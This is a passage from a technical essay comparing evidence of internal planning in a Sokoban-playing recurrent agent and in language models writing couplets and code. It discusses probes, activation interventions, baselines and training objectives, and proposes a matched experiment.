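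Part of this difference comes from the tasks. In Sokoban, the targets are visible on the board, so the agent mainly has to work out the route. In a couplet, the first line fixes only the rhyme sound, so the language model has to choose the final word, and many sentences could lead to it. Probes would therefore find a route in the Sokoban agent and a final word in the language model even if both planned in the same way.

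The look-ahead distances are also hard to compare. A Sokoban agent chooses among four moves, and pushing a box along a corridor takes many moves that involve no real choice. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 128,256 in Llama 3.1 70B and 262,208 in Gemma 3 27B, according to Ma and Rui. The distance also depends on the text, since Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that models prepared further ahead for path-finding than for an artificial grammar. But the agent's hidden state contains readable information about every step along the way. Studies of couplets have found information about the end of the line in advance, but very little about the words before it until the model is about to write them.

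In Sokoban, a plan almost automatically covers the steps in between. Whether later squares influence earlier ones needed evidence, and they do. Paths grow back from the target, and a wall far along a path weakens it all the way back to the last junction. A language model, by contrast, can represent the last word of a line and write the middle without regard to it. Qwen3 14B seems to write most of its couplets this way, although it does adapt an article to the noun that follows.

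### Where the plan sits and how it forms

The Sokoban agent recomputes every square at every tick, so it can erase a bad path in the place where the path was stored. A language model that writes from left to right never changes the hidden state at an earlier token. If "rabbit" is active at the newline and the rest of the line makes it a poor ending, it stays active there, and a better word has to become active at a later token and outweigh it. In most open models, the causally important rhyme information stays on the last word of the first line, where it is a record of something the model has read.

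An internal plan doesn't have to grow over several ticks, however. The Sokoban ResNet has no memory between moves, so its plan forms across the layers of a single pass, as a language model's must. Gemma 3 27B does something comparable on a small scale when it moves the rhyme to the newline around layer 30 of 62. The ResNet's plan doesn't improve from one move to the next. The couplet studies didn't look for such improvement in language models, although Wu and colleagues showed with padded multiplication problems that transformers can use spare tokens.

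### Rivals and generality

Competition between candidate plans is the clearest mechanical difference. In the Sokoban agent, researchers found the connections through which one direction suppresses another, and when they cut those connections, both routes stayed active. In language models, researchers have found candidates but no such connections. "Rabbit" and "habit" are both active in Claude, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues detected information about a correct path that the model didn't take. Nobody knows how these models pick one candidate over another.

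The Sokoban agent uses the same extension kernels on every level, and Taufeeque and colleagues found similar ones in four more training runs. Hanna and Ameisen did not find this uniformity in language models. They think whether a model plans on a given task depends on the model's capacity, the task's complexity, and how much the task matters for the training loss, so models acquire planning abilities piecemeal. For example, a model may learn to plan for "an" but not for couplets because articles are more common and the model is too small to learn both.

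Two models can also solve the same problem in different ways. When Nainani and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the carrot couplet, it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." One group of features behind "habit" responded to sounds such as "et", and another to phrases about compulsion such as "had to grab". The features promoting "habit" mattered only at the last word. On code, Gemma switched between planning and improvising, even from one token to the next, and Nainani and colleagues found no rule that predicted which it would do.

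This comparison is a little unfair to language models, because the Sokoban agent does only one task. A convolutional network also applies the same weights at every square, so some of its uniformity is built in. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a DRC agent trained on Mini PacMan, but the work on extension kernels covers only Sokoban.

### The four tests

The next table shows how the systems with the most evidence do on the four tests. The code column refers to instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B.

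| Test | DRC agent | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | Gemma 2 2B on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A probe predicts the later step better than a baseline | passes | not tested | partly, since no baseline saw only the first line's last word | not tested for articles | not tested |
| 2. Changing the representation changes the later step | passes for boxes, less reliably for the agent's own steps | passes | passes for rhyme sounds | passes | passes in 13 of 60 exercises |
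| 3. The representation prepares the steps in between | passes | passes in a worked example, frequency unknown | weak evidence | passes for articles, little sign in couplets | the steps change, but whether they suit the target is not tested |
| 4. The network compares candidates or replaces a poor one | passes the weak form, strong form disputed | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |

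A pass means different things in different columns. On the third test, the DRC agent passes for routes across the whole board, and Qwen3 14B passes for one article. The 13 exercises in the code column automatically pass the second test, because Nainani and colleagues applied the label "planning" only when suppressing a feature removed the later token.

The entry for Gemma 3 27B on the second test is less certain than it looks, because Ma and Rui leave open whether the model uses the newline in ordinary writing or the newline affects the rhyme only when an experimenter has intervened there.

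"Not tested" in the last row means that the studies found candidates but didn't set up a situation in which a model would have to reject one by itself, so it doesn't count as a failure. The closest case was the exercise on tetrahedral numbers, where the experimenters removed the bad candidate themselves.

### The arguments for one kind of plan and for two

Someone who thinks the networks plan alike would say that they differ mostly in format. Claude's representation of "rabbit" is active before the line begins, leads Claude to end the line with that word, and helps select "like" several words before it. The planned later step therefore influences an earlier one, as it does when the Sokoban agent builds a path back from a target. Hanna and Ameisen see a recurring pattern in the successful circuits of Qwen3, in which features for the planned word activate other features that adjust the words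 before it.

Like the Sokoban agent, language models may also represent which moves are possible. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) examined models trained on sequences of valid actions in planning puzzles such as Blocksworld. Their hidden states linearly encoded whether an action was valid, along with some facts about the state of the puzzle. In some cases the hidden states separated valid from invalid actions when the models' output probabilities did not. Training on a wider range of states, including random sequences of moves, improved the result. The extension kernels and negative values at walls play a similar role in the Sokoban agent. Knowing which moves are legal is part of planning, but a model could know this and still choose its moves one step at a time, so these results are not evidence of a plan.

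The two kinds of network may not hold the same kind of plan. Bush and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of potential future actions, and a language model's single target word isn't a sequence. Most open models don't even hold a target word when the line begins, since they retrieve a sound near the end of the line. Researchers also found little sign that the middle of a Qwen3 couplet prepared for its rhyme.

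Requiring a plan to be a sequence may be too strict for text, though. If a model can easily produce each word from the target and the words so far, it gains nothing by storing the words in between. This is a good argument, but it relies on the third test, because the target would then have to influence the words along the way. For anything longer than a short phrase, the evidence of that influence comes mainly from a few couplets written by Claude.

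A second reply is that the open models are small, and planning improves with size. Planning does improve with size in Qwen3, both for articles and for short phrases in prose. The couplet results fit this pattern less well, because size doesn't predict which models use the newline.

The two kinds of network seem more likely to hold different kinds of plan than the same kind. Both form an early representation that causes a later event, but researchers have shown only in the DRC agent that the network also fills in the steps over a long distance and replaces one set of steps with another.

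### What training rewards

The Sokoban agent learns from the reward it collects over a whole level. A bad push can prevent it from earning the bonus for every box it has not yet placed, so the reward it learns from reflects the later effects of that push.

Language models learn mostly by predicting the next token of existing text. At every position they receive the correct earlier text rather than their own output, which is called *teacher forcing*. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, argue that this can remove the incentive to plan when an earlier token depends on a later one. Their example is a star-shaped set of paths leading out from a single starting point.

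Suppose the arms are 1–4–9–3 and 1–6–2–8. The model reads the connections and has to write the path from 1 to 8. To choose 6 as the first step, it must trace the arm back from 8. After that it can ignore the goal, because 2 is the only new point connected to 6, and 8 is the only new point connected to 2. In training, the model sees the correct 6 before it predicts 2, even if it would have chosen 4. So it learns to look up the next connection, which works at every step but the first. Once it does this perfectly, it learns nothing more from those steps, and the first step alone gives it too little to learn from.

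Two later papers are relevant to this explanation. In *The Factorization Curse* (2024), a model solved the star task reliably after training with an objective that doesn't tie it to one prediction order. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) describes another experiment, in which withholding the earlier answers from the model's input during training helped, but not consistently.

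Next-token training doesn't always prevent planning. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' models learned to solve most short path puzzles this way, and Qwen3 14B learned to prepare for its nouns. Hanna and Ameisen think teacher forcing only reduces the pressure to plan. A model that expects "a" where the text has "an accountant" is penalized only on that token, because training then supplies the "an", which makes the noun easy to predict. They add that planning, especially backward planning, is hard to learn because each kind of sentence needs its own way of preparing for the target. Models may therefore learn to plan only after they have exhausted simpler ways of reducing the loss.

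Training a model to predict other people's text also does little to reward committing to one plan. The poet has already chosen the ending of any couplet in the training data, so if "rabbit" and "habit" are both likely, the best prediction at the line break allows for both. A model that settled on "rabbit" would do worse whenever the poet had written "habit". The Sokoban agent's own pushes determine what happens next, so it does better by settling on one route. This difference would explain why candidates coexist in Claude but suppress each other in Sokoban, though nobody has tested that explanation.

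If training pressure is the cause, language models that learn from the results of their own outputs should plan more. Hanna and Ameisen suggest this for *on-policy reinforcement learning*, which trains a model on text it has generated itself. The evidence so far is indirect. Nainani and colleagues had expected later training to strengthen planning, but instruction tuning seemed only to refine what the base model already did. None of the studies follows a planned word through reinforcement learning on whole tasks. In Sokoban, reward training produced a readable plan in the ResNet, which has no recurrent memory. We still lack a comparison with an agent trained only to copy an expert's next move.

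### Irreversible moves and written plans

In Sokoban, a push into a corner can't be undone, so a hasty move can make a level unsolvable. The general puzzle is PSPACE-complete, which means that no known method solves all large levels in a reasonable time. A language model can't delete a token either, but an early choice usually does less harm in text. Almost any half-finished line can still reach some rhyme, as in Gemma 2 2B's "crunchy habit". Code lies somewhere in between, because a wrong symbol can break a program.

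The Sokoban agent also can plan only in its hidden state. Its only outputs are moves, each of which reduces its reward, and when it needs more time it walks in circles. A language model can write down its steps, reread them and correct them. Bush and colleagues compare their agent's revisions with those of DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained largely by reinforcement learning, which corrects itself in its written reasoning. So the closest counterpart of a revised Sokoban route may be a paragraph of text, and weak planning within a single line of verse is little evidence of how well a model plans when it can write first.

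However, a model's written plan can differ from its internal one. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, but its features had estimated the size of the sum and looked up the last digit in parallel. Similarly, a model could write out one route to a goal while other computations shaped its choices.

### Reasoning from Sokoban to language models

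The Sokoban work shows that a network built and trained only to produce the next output can learn to plan, which undermines one argument for doubting that language models do. The DRC agent has no built-in search and no supplied model of the game, yet it learned to build routes and drop bad ones. It also shows that planning doesn't require billions of parameters. Hanna and Ameisen find that planning grows with size in Qwen3, but those models divide their capacity among many tasks, while the agent uses all of its capacity for one. A small language model may not plan its rhymes because training put its limited capacity to better use on other tasks.

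The Sokoban agent's plans don't imply that language models hold similar ones. The two networks differ in architecture, training and task, so we can't tell from the agent which of these produced its planning. Bush and colleagues say it remains unanswered whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Language models that work as agents, trained with rewards for finishing long tasks, are more like the Sokoban agent. It would be reasonable to expect more internal planning in them than in a model that completes couplets, though this is only a hypothesis.

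A plan in a language model might not be easy to find. Researchers knew where to look in the Sokoban agent because its memory has one place for each square of the board. A plan to finish a software project has no such layout, so failing to find a route of arrows in a language model would be almost no evidence about whether the model had a plan of another form.

Taufeeque and colleagues present their agent as proof that learned systems can pursue goals by internal reasoning, but they consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents, which appear to reason, optimize a goal internally. Conversely, finding only local planning in Qwen3 doesn't weaken the evidence that the Sokoban agent plans, because that evidence comes from editing the agent's own routes.

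## What do the different methods hide?

Some of the differences between the two kinds of network come from the methods. The Sokoban probes used labels that describe a whole route, while most probes on language models used a label for a single word. When researchers tried word-like labels on the Sokoban agent, it looked much less like a planner. The studies also differ in their baselines, measures of success and choice of examples, so a higher score for one kind of network is not evidence of a stronger plan.

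### Labels

At each step of a Sokoban level, a probe classifies 64 squares, and the correct labels together describe a route. For a couplet, a probe predicts only the word that ends the second line. It can detect a planned ending, but it would miss a planned phrase or sentence structure unless the ending depended on that phrase or structure.

In Sokoban, the closest match to a rhyme word is the next target the agent will fill, because it specifies the destination but not the route. The 2024 probes of Taufeeque and colleagues read this label far less well than the box directions, and edits based on it hardly ever changed the agent's move as intended. If they had tested only this label, they might have concluded that the agent hardly plans.

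Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the Sokoban agent's action a fixed number of moves ahead, and these did little better than probes on the raw board. Look-ahead probes for ordinary text also use a fixed distance, and their accuracy drops within a few tokens. Since such probes also do poorly on an agent that plans, this drop is weak evidence that language models don't plan.

A closer counterpart of the Sokoban labels would mark whether each common word occurs anywhere in the coming line. Like the box directions, these labels would leave out timing. A probe could recover several words of a planned line without their order, although the baseline would have to account for words such as "the" that occur in most lines.

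Both kinds of label record what the network finally did. If a probe detects a route that the Sokoban agent later drops, that counts as an error. So does reading "habit" at the newline when Claude ends the next line with "rabbit". Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) had the same problem when they predicted each channel's values from the board and the agent's later moves. They call their correlations lower bounds, partly because the channels also represent routes that the agent later rejects. Labels from final behaviour therefore make either network look as if it holds a single plan.

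Researchers who study language models sometimes choose the label themselves. In the a/an task, Hanna and Ameisen assumed that each description had one expected noun. When they supplied the correct article, Qwen3 models larger than 4B wrote that noun more than 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, a model may have planned a different noun, and a search for features of the expected noun would miss that plan. Sokoban labels avoid this problem because they come from the agent's own moves.

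### Baselines and control tasks

A probe's score is informative only if the baseline can't match it. Ma and Rui's unigram model for ordinary prose takes no input and uses only word frequencies, so any hidden state that reflects a text's topic will help a probe beat it. The raw-board baseline in Sokoban at least takes the contents of a square or a patch of squares as input.

In couplets, the last word of the first line often predicts the last word of the second. Suppose a model completes 100 couplets whose first lines end in "fright", and 60 of its second lines end in "night". A lookup table that always answers "night" after "fright" would be right 60 times. A newline probe with the same score may have recovered only "fright", which the model has already read. If the probe is right 75 times, the extra 15 must come from something else in the first line, such as its topic, or from a choice the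 model has made. A second baseline trained on the whole first line would help separate these two sources. Both baselines should be as simple as the probe, because a powerful enough classifier could imitate the language model itself.

Ma and Rui instead compare the newline with the tokens after it. They call a hidden state planning-compatible only if the rhyme word is much easier to decode there than at other positions. This test shows where the information is, but not whether the model chose the word or remembered it. It would also miss planning in a model whose planned word was equally easy to decode throughout the line.

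Another concern is that a large probe can memorise its training data. Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 numbers in each hidden state and 262,208 tokens in its vocabulary, so a linear probe from one to the other has about 1.4 billion weights. Ma and Rui trained theirs on 1,000 couplets. Most of the weights are for tokens that never end a line, but the probe still has more weights for each ending word than it had couplets to train on. Bush and colleagues fitted 160 weights to roughly 6.8 million labeled squares, so their probe could memorise very little.

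*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a check for memorised labels. In a control task, researchers give each word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears, and train the same probe to predict it. The network should not represent these random labels, so the probe can succeed only by learning which label goes with each word. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

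For couplets, researchers could assign each first-line ending a random partner word, such as "spoon" for "fright". Suppose the probe predicts the real ending in 50% of new couplets and the random partner in 45%. Its selectivity is then only five points, and most of its success could come from recognising the first line's last word and memorising a partner for it.

A highly selective probe would still need the rhyme-word baseline. "Fright" sounds like "night" but not like "spoon", so a probe could learn the real pairs more easily than the random ones even if the model hadn't chosen a word.

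Ma and Rui cite Hewitt and Liang's warning that a probe can memorise labels, and respond with activation patching. Patching shows whether a model uses the hidden state, but not how much of the probe's score came from memorising, so a study that reports both a score and a patching result still needs Hewitt and Liang's control task.

### Readable but apparently unused

Probes can decode information that a network doesn't need. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2021) found that models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another also encoded linguistic properties irrelevant to the task.

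In both fields, probes have read plans that interventions rarely changed. In Sokoban, the 2024 probe read the agent's own steps fairly well, but edits made with that probe seldom changed them. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, probes could read the rhyme at the newline, but replacing the newline's hidden state almost never changed the rhyme. The two failed interventions have different explanations.

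In Sokoban, the probe's direction was poor. In the 2025 study, direct edits to the agent-movement channels worked far more often than edits along that direction, so the agent does use this information.

Editing a hidden state along a good probe's direction can change the probe's prediction without changing what the agent does. Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, both zero. The first is a path channel, and the agent turns once it reaches 3. The second is correlated with the first but doesn't affect turning. If the second is less noisy, the probe may learn the weights 1 and 2. The smallest edit that raises the logit to 10 then adds 2 to the first number and 4 to the second. The probe now predicts the new direction, but the agent doesn't turn because the first number is still below 3. Setting only the first number to 10 gives the same logit and makes the agent turn.

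A poor direction can't explain the result at the newline, because patching replaced the whole hidden state at every layer. A more likely complication is that the last word of the first line also encodes the rhyme. When Ma and Rui replaced the last word's state, the newline could attend to it and pick up the new rhyme, leaving both tokens with the same rhyme. When they replaced the newline's state, the last word still carried the old rhyme. This was a harder test, because the newline's new state had to override conflicting information.

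One result suggests that Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B read the last word directly. Replacing the last word's state at a single layer switched rhymes at high rates throughout the network, even in late layers, where the newline would already have received its own copy. Blocking later tokens from attending to the last word would test whether the newline's copy is enough for the model to rhyme. Maar and colleagues did this in Gemma 3 27B, which still rhymed well.

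An edit that has no effect is weak evidence that the model has no plan until researchers have tried a better direction and looked for a second copy of the plan. Probes can also miss states that matter, as they did in the image models that count objects.

### Success rates that don't measure the same thing

The table collects some of the most prominent success rates for interventions.

| Study | What the researchers edited | Rate | What counted as a success |
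|---|---|---|---|
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 | box direction, one chosen alternative | 49.3% | the next move follows the edit |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 | box direction, best case | 82.5% | any of three alternatives works |
| Bush and colleagues | box route, layer 3 | 80.6% | the agent solves the level by the long route |
| Ma and Rui | Gemma 3 27B's newline, replaced at the best layer | 63% | the line ends with the new rhyme |
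| Ma and Rui | Gemma 3 27B's newline, steered | 85% to 95% | the line ends with the new rhyme |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3 8B and 14B, rhyme features | about 40% | the line ends with a full rhyme |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku's newline | 70% | the line ends with the injected word |

The two rows for Gemma 3 27B concern the same token, yet they differ by at least 22 points. The steering vectors average over 100 first lines for each rhyme family, and Ma and Rui multiply them by 1.5, which may push the model harder than swapping in a single hidden state does. The results also depend on the definition of success, since Hanna and Ameisen's figure rises to as much as 60% if only the vowel has to match.

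The best-case measure in Sokoban gives each position three chances. If three independent attempts each succeed 49.3% of the time, at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − 0.493)³ = 0.87

Three independent attempts at the single-direction success rate would produce about the same increases as those measured. For box pushes, they would raise the rate from 49.3% to 87.0%, and the measured best-case rate was 82.5%. For the agent's own steps, they would raise it from 7.1% to 19.8%, and the best-case rate was 20.7%. The increase for box pushes is therefore no evidence that edits fail mostly where the new push would leave a box stuck.

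The scores for path channels also count a success if the agent takes any alternative move, so the best-case scores are the right comparison for them. If the three attempts are independent, a score of 53.2% for the agent's steps corresponds to about 22% for a single chosen direction, about three times the probe's 7.1%. For boxes, 86.3% corresponds to about 48%, almost the same as the probe's 49.3%.

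Researchers could make the rates more comparable by adjusting them for what a meaningless edit achieves (the floor, f) and what the network does at best (the ceiling, c):

adjusted rate = (s − f) / (c − f)

where s is the measured rate. In the levels with two box routes, random vectors succeeded 31.5% of the time at layer 1 and 4.1% at layer 3. With a ceiling of 100%, the probe's 56.2% at layer 1 becomes 36%, while its 80.6% at layer 3 becomes 80%. For Qwen3 14B, with a ceiling of about 60%, the adjustment goes the other way. If the floor is close to zero, its 40% becomes about 67%. Ma and Rui measured a floor for patching at the last word by inserting zeros, or a hidden state from a sentence about sunny weather, and almost no lines switched to the new rhyme.

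The studies also differ in how they set the strength of their edits. Hanna and Ameisen chose multipliers of −3 and 7 by manual search. Lindsey and colleagues had to set the synonym features to six times their normal activity to make Claude give a synonym instead of an antonym. Taufeeque and colleagues searched a range of strengths for each probe. A strong edit can show that a mechanism exists, but a success rate reported at the best of many strengths overstates how well the edit works, unless researchers choose the strength on one set of examples and measure the rate on another.

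### Which examples the researchers chose

The number of test cases is often smaller than it looks. Bush and colleagues used 200 levels of each type, but these came from only 25 designs. Their margins of error describe variation between probes, so they don't show how much the rate would change with new designs.

Ma and Rui's patching rates come from only five pairs of first lines. When they treat the pair as the unit, the 63% for Gemma 3 27B has an interval from 48% to 78%. Results from one pair can mislead. For example, at the last word in Qwen3 32B, "fright" and "fear" alone gave 90% at the best layer, while all five pairs together gave 74%. Words such as "grief" and "pain" mean nearly the same, which isolates the sound well, but the pairs resemble each other because all ten words have one syllable and come from a narrow range of moods.

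Other studies selected cases by their outcome. Nainani and colleagues did this with 13 coding exercises, and Lindsey and colleagues did it with prompts that their tools explained well. Lindsey and colleagues labeled features before measuring the effects of interventions, so they couldn't fit the labels to the results, but this doesn't make the prompts representative.

The selection of test cases can also lower a score, because an edit can fail in more ways in a hard Sokoban level than in one with two clear routes. The choice of task can even rule out planning. In Hanna and Ameisen's story test, one model continued with "a small, curious fox darted into the garage". Many animals can be small and curious, so the model had little need to prepare for "fox". The lack of preparation there is weak evidence about whether the model could prepare when a sentence requires it.

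### What probes and replacement models can't detect

If a replacement model misses a feature, the language model can seem to lack it. In the is/are task, Hanna and Ameisen found features for the planned number mainly when the answer was 1, 2 or 3. They couldn't tell whether Qwen3 represents small numbers specially or whether the transcoder had missed the features for larger ones. Lindsey and colleagues found no planned word in half of their poems, which leaves the same uncertainty.

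Attribution graphs also treat attention as fixed. When Claude names the opposite of "small", one crucial step seems to work by changing which tokens the model attends to. The graph can't represent this step, and Lindsey and colleagues call it a kind of counterexample that exposes a weakness of their method. Qwen3's look-back to the first line of a couplet is the same type of step, so Hanna and Ameisen needed interventions to show that it happens.

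They also limit each graph to 7,500 features and display only enough of them to account for 80% of the total influence. This makes the graphs readable, but if a model spread its plan over many weak features, pruning could remove most of it.

The Sokoban methods have gaps too. The 2025 analysis failed to label 21 of the agent's 96 channels, which may contain part of the still unexplained mechanism for switching between boxes. Erasing the memory stored in these and the other non-path channels did little harm, but the agent may still use them for something it recomputes at every step.

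Language models appear to have more separate circuits than the Sokoban agent partly because the two were studied with different tools. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that an attribution graph explains one prompt, whereas their analysis of the agent's weights applies to every input. Explaining prompts one at a time tends to produce many separate circuits. With an attribution graph for each Sokoban level, the agent might also appear to have a different circuit for each level.

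### A matched test

To remove these differences, researchers could give a language model and a DRC agent the same Sokoban levels, drawn at random from the medium set. They would write the boards and moves as text for the language model, with one token per square and one per move, so that a look-ahead distance of ten would mean ten moves for both networks. The language model should get the opening board twice, because it reads from left to right and its hidden state at a square in the first copy contains nothing about later squares. In the second copy, the hidden state at every square can draw on the whole board. Both networks would get the new board after every move, and the language model could write only moves, so it would have to do any planning internally.

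The test needs four networks because a difference between the DRC agent and the language model could come from how they were trained. One of each would learn from the reward for finishing levels, and another of each would learn to copy an expert's next move. The results would show whether a language model can represent a route when the task requires one, but not how often it plans when it writes poetry.

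For every square, the labels would be the direction of the next box push, taken from each network's own later moves. A second label would be the next target the network fills, which corresponds to a planned rhyme word. Each probe would have two checks:

- a baseline of the same size that gets the raw board through the same window
- a control task in which each combination of square and contents has a fixed random direction

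Since the language model's hidden states are much larger than the Sokoban agent's, researchers could compress them to 32 numbers per layer, so that both probes have 160 weights. They should also fit a full-size probe, in case the compression discards the plan. In case the model doesn't store its plan by square, they should fit another probe on the last token before the first move.

Each test level for the interventions would have two open routes, one short and one long. A second version would have a wall across the short route, so the network plans the long one. The researchers would copy the hidden states at the squares along both routes from the second version into the first, leaving out the square with the wall. The intervention would succeed if the network then took the long route to the end. The floor would be how often the network takes the long route after receiving states from an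 unrelated level, and the ceiling would be how often it takes that route by itself in the blocked levels. The copied states could carry information about the wall as well as the route, so a second edit should use only the probe's directions for the long route. The researchers would choose layers and strengths on one half of the levels and report results on the other.

The table shows what three hypotheses predict for the language model, given that the DRC agent should behave as in the second column.

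| Measurement | It holds a route | It holds only a destination | It works out each move as it comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box directions 20 moves ahead, read before the first move | well above the baseline | near the baseline | near the baseline |
| Next target, read before the first move | above the baseline | above the baseline | near the baseline |
| Steering towards the long route at squares far from the box | earlier pushes change to lead there | no change | no change |
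| Steering towards a different target | a new route forms at once | the destination changes, and the moves adapt one by one | no lasting change |
| Five extra copies of the opening board | the readable route improves | only the target reading may improve | no improvement |
| A new wall across a distant part of the route | the readable route changes at once | the moves change near the wall | the moves change near the wall |

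Comparing all four networks would then help explain the result. If reward for whole levels produces routes, the two networks trained on reward should have them and the two trained to copy should not. If the layout of the DRC agent's memory produces routes, both DRC agents should have them and neither language model should.

If the probes found nothing in the language model but copying hidden states still redirected it, the result would be ambiguous. The model might store a route in a form that linear probes can't read, or it might have reacted to the copied information about the wall. The DRC agent trained on reward serves as a check on the procedure, because two teams have already read and edited its routes. If the test failed to find a route in that agent, a negative result for the language model would be no evidence that the model lacks one.
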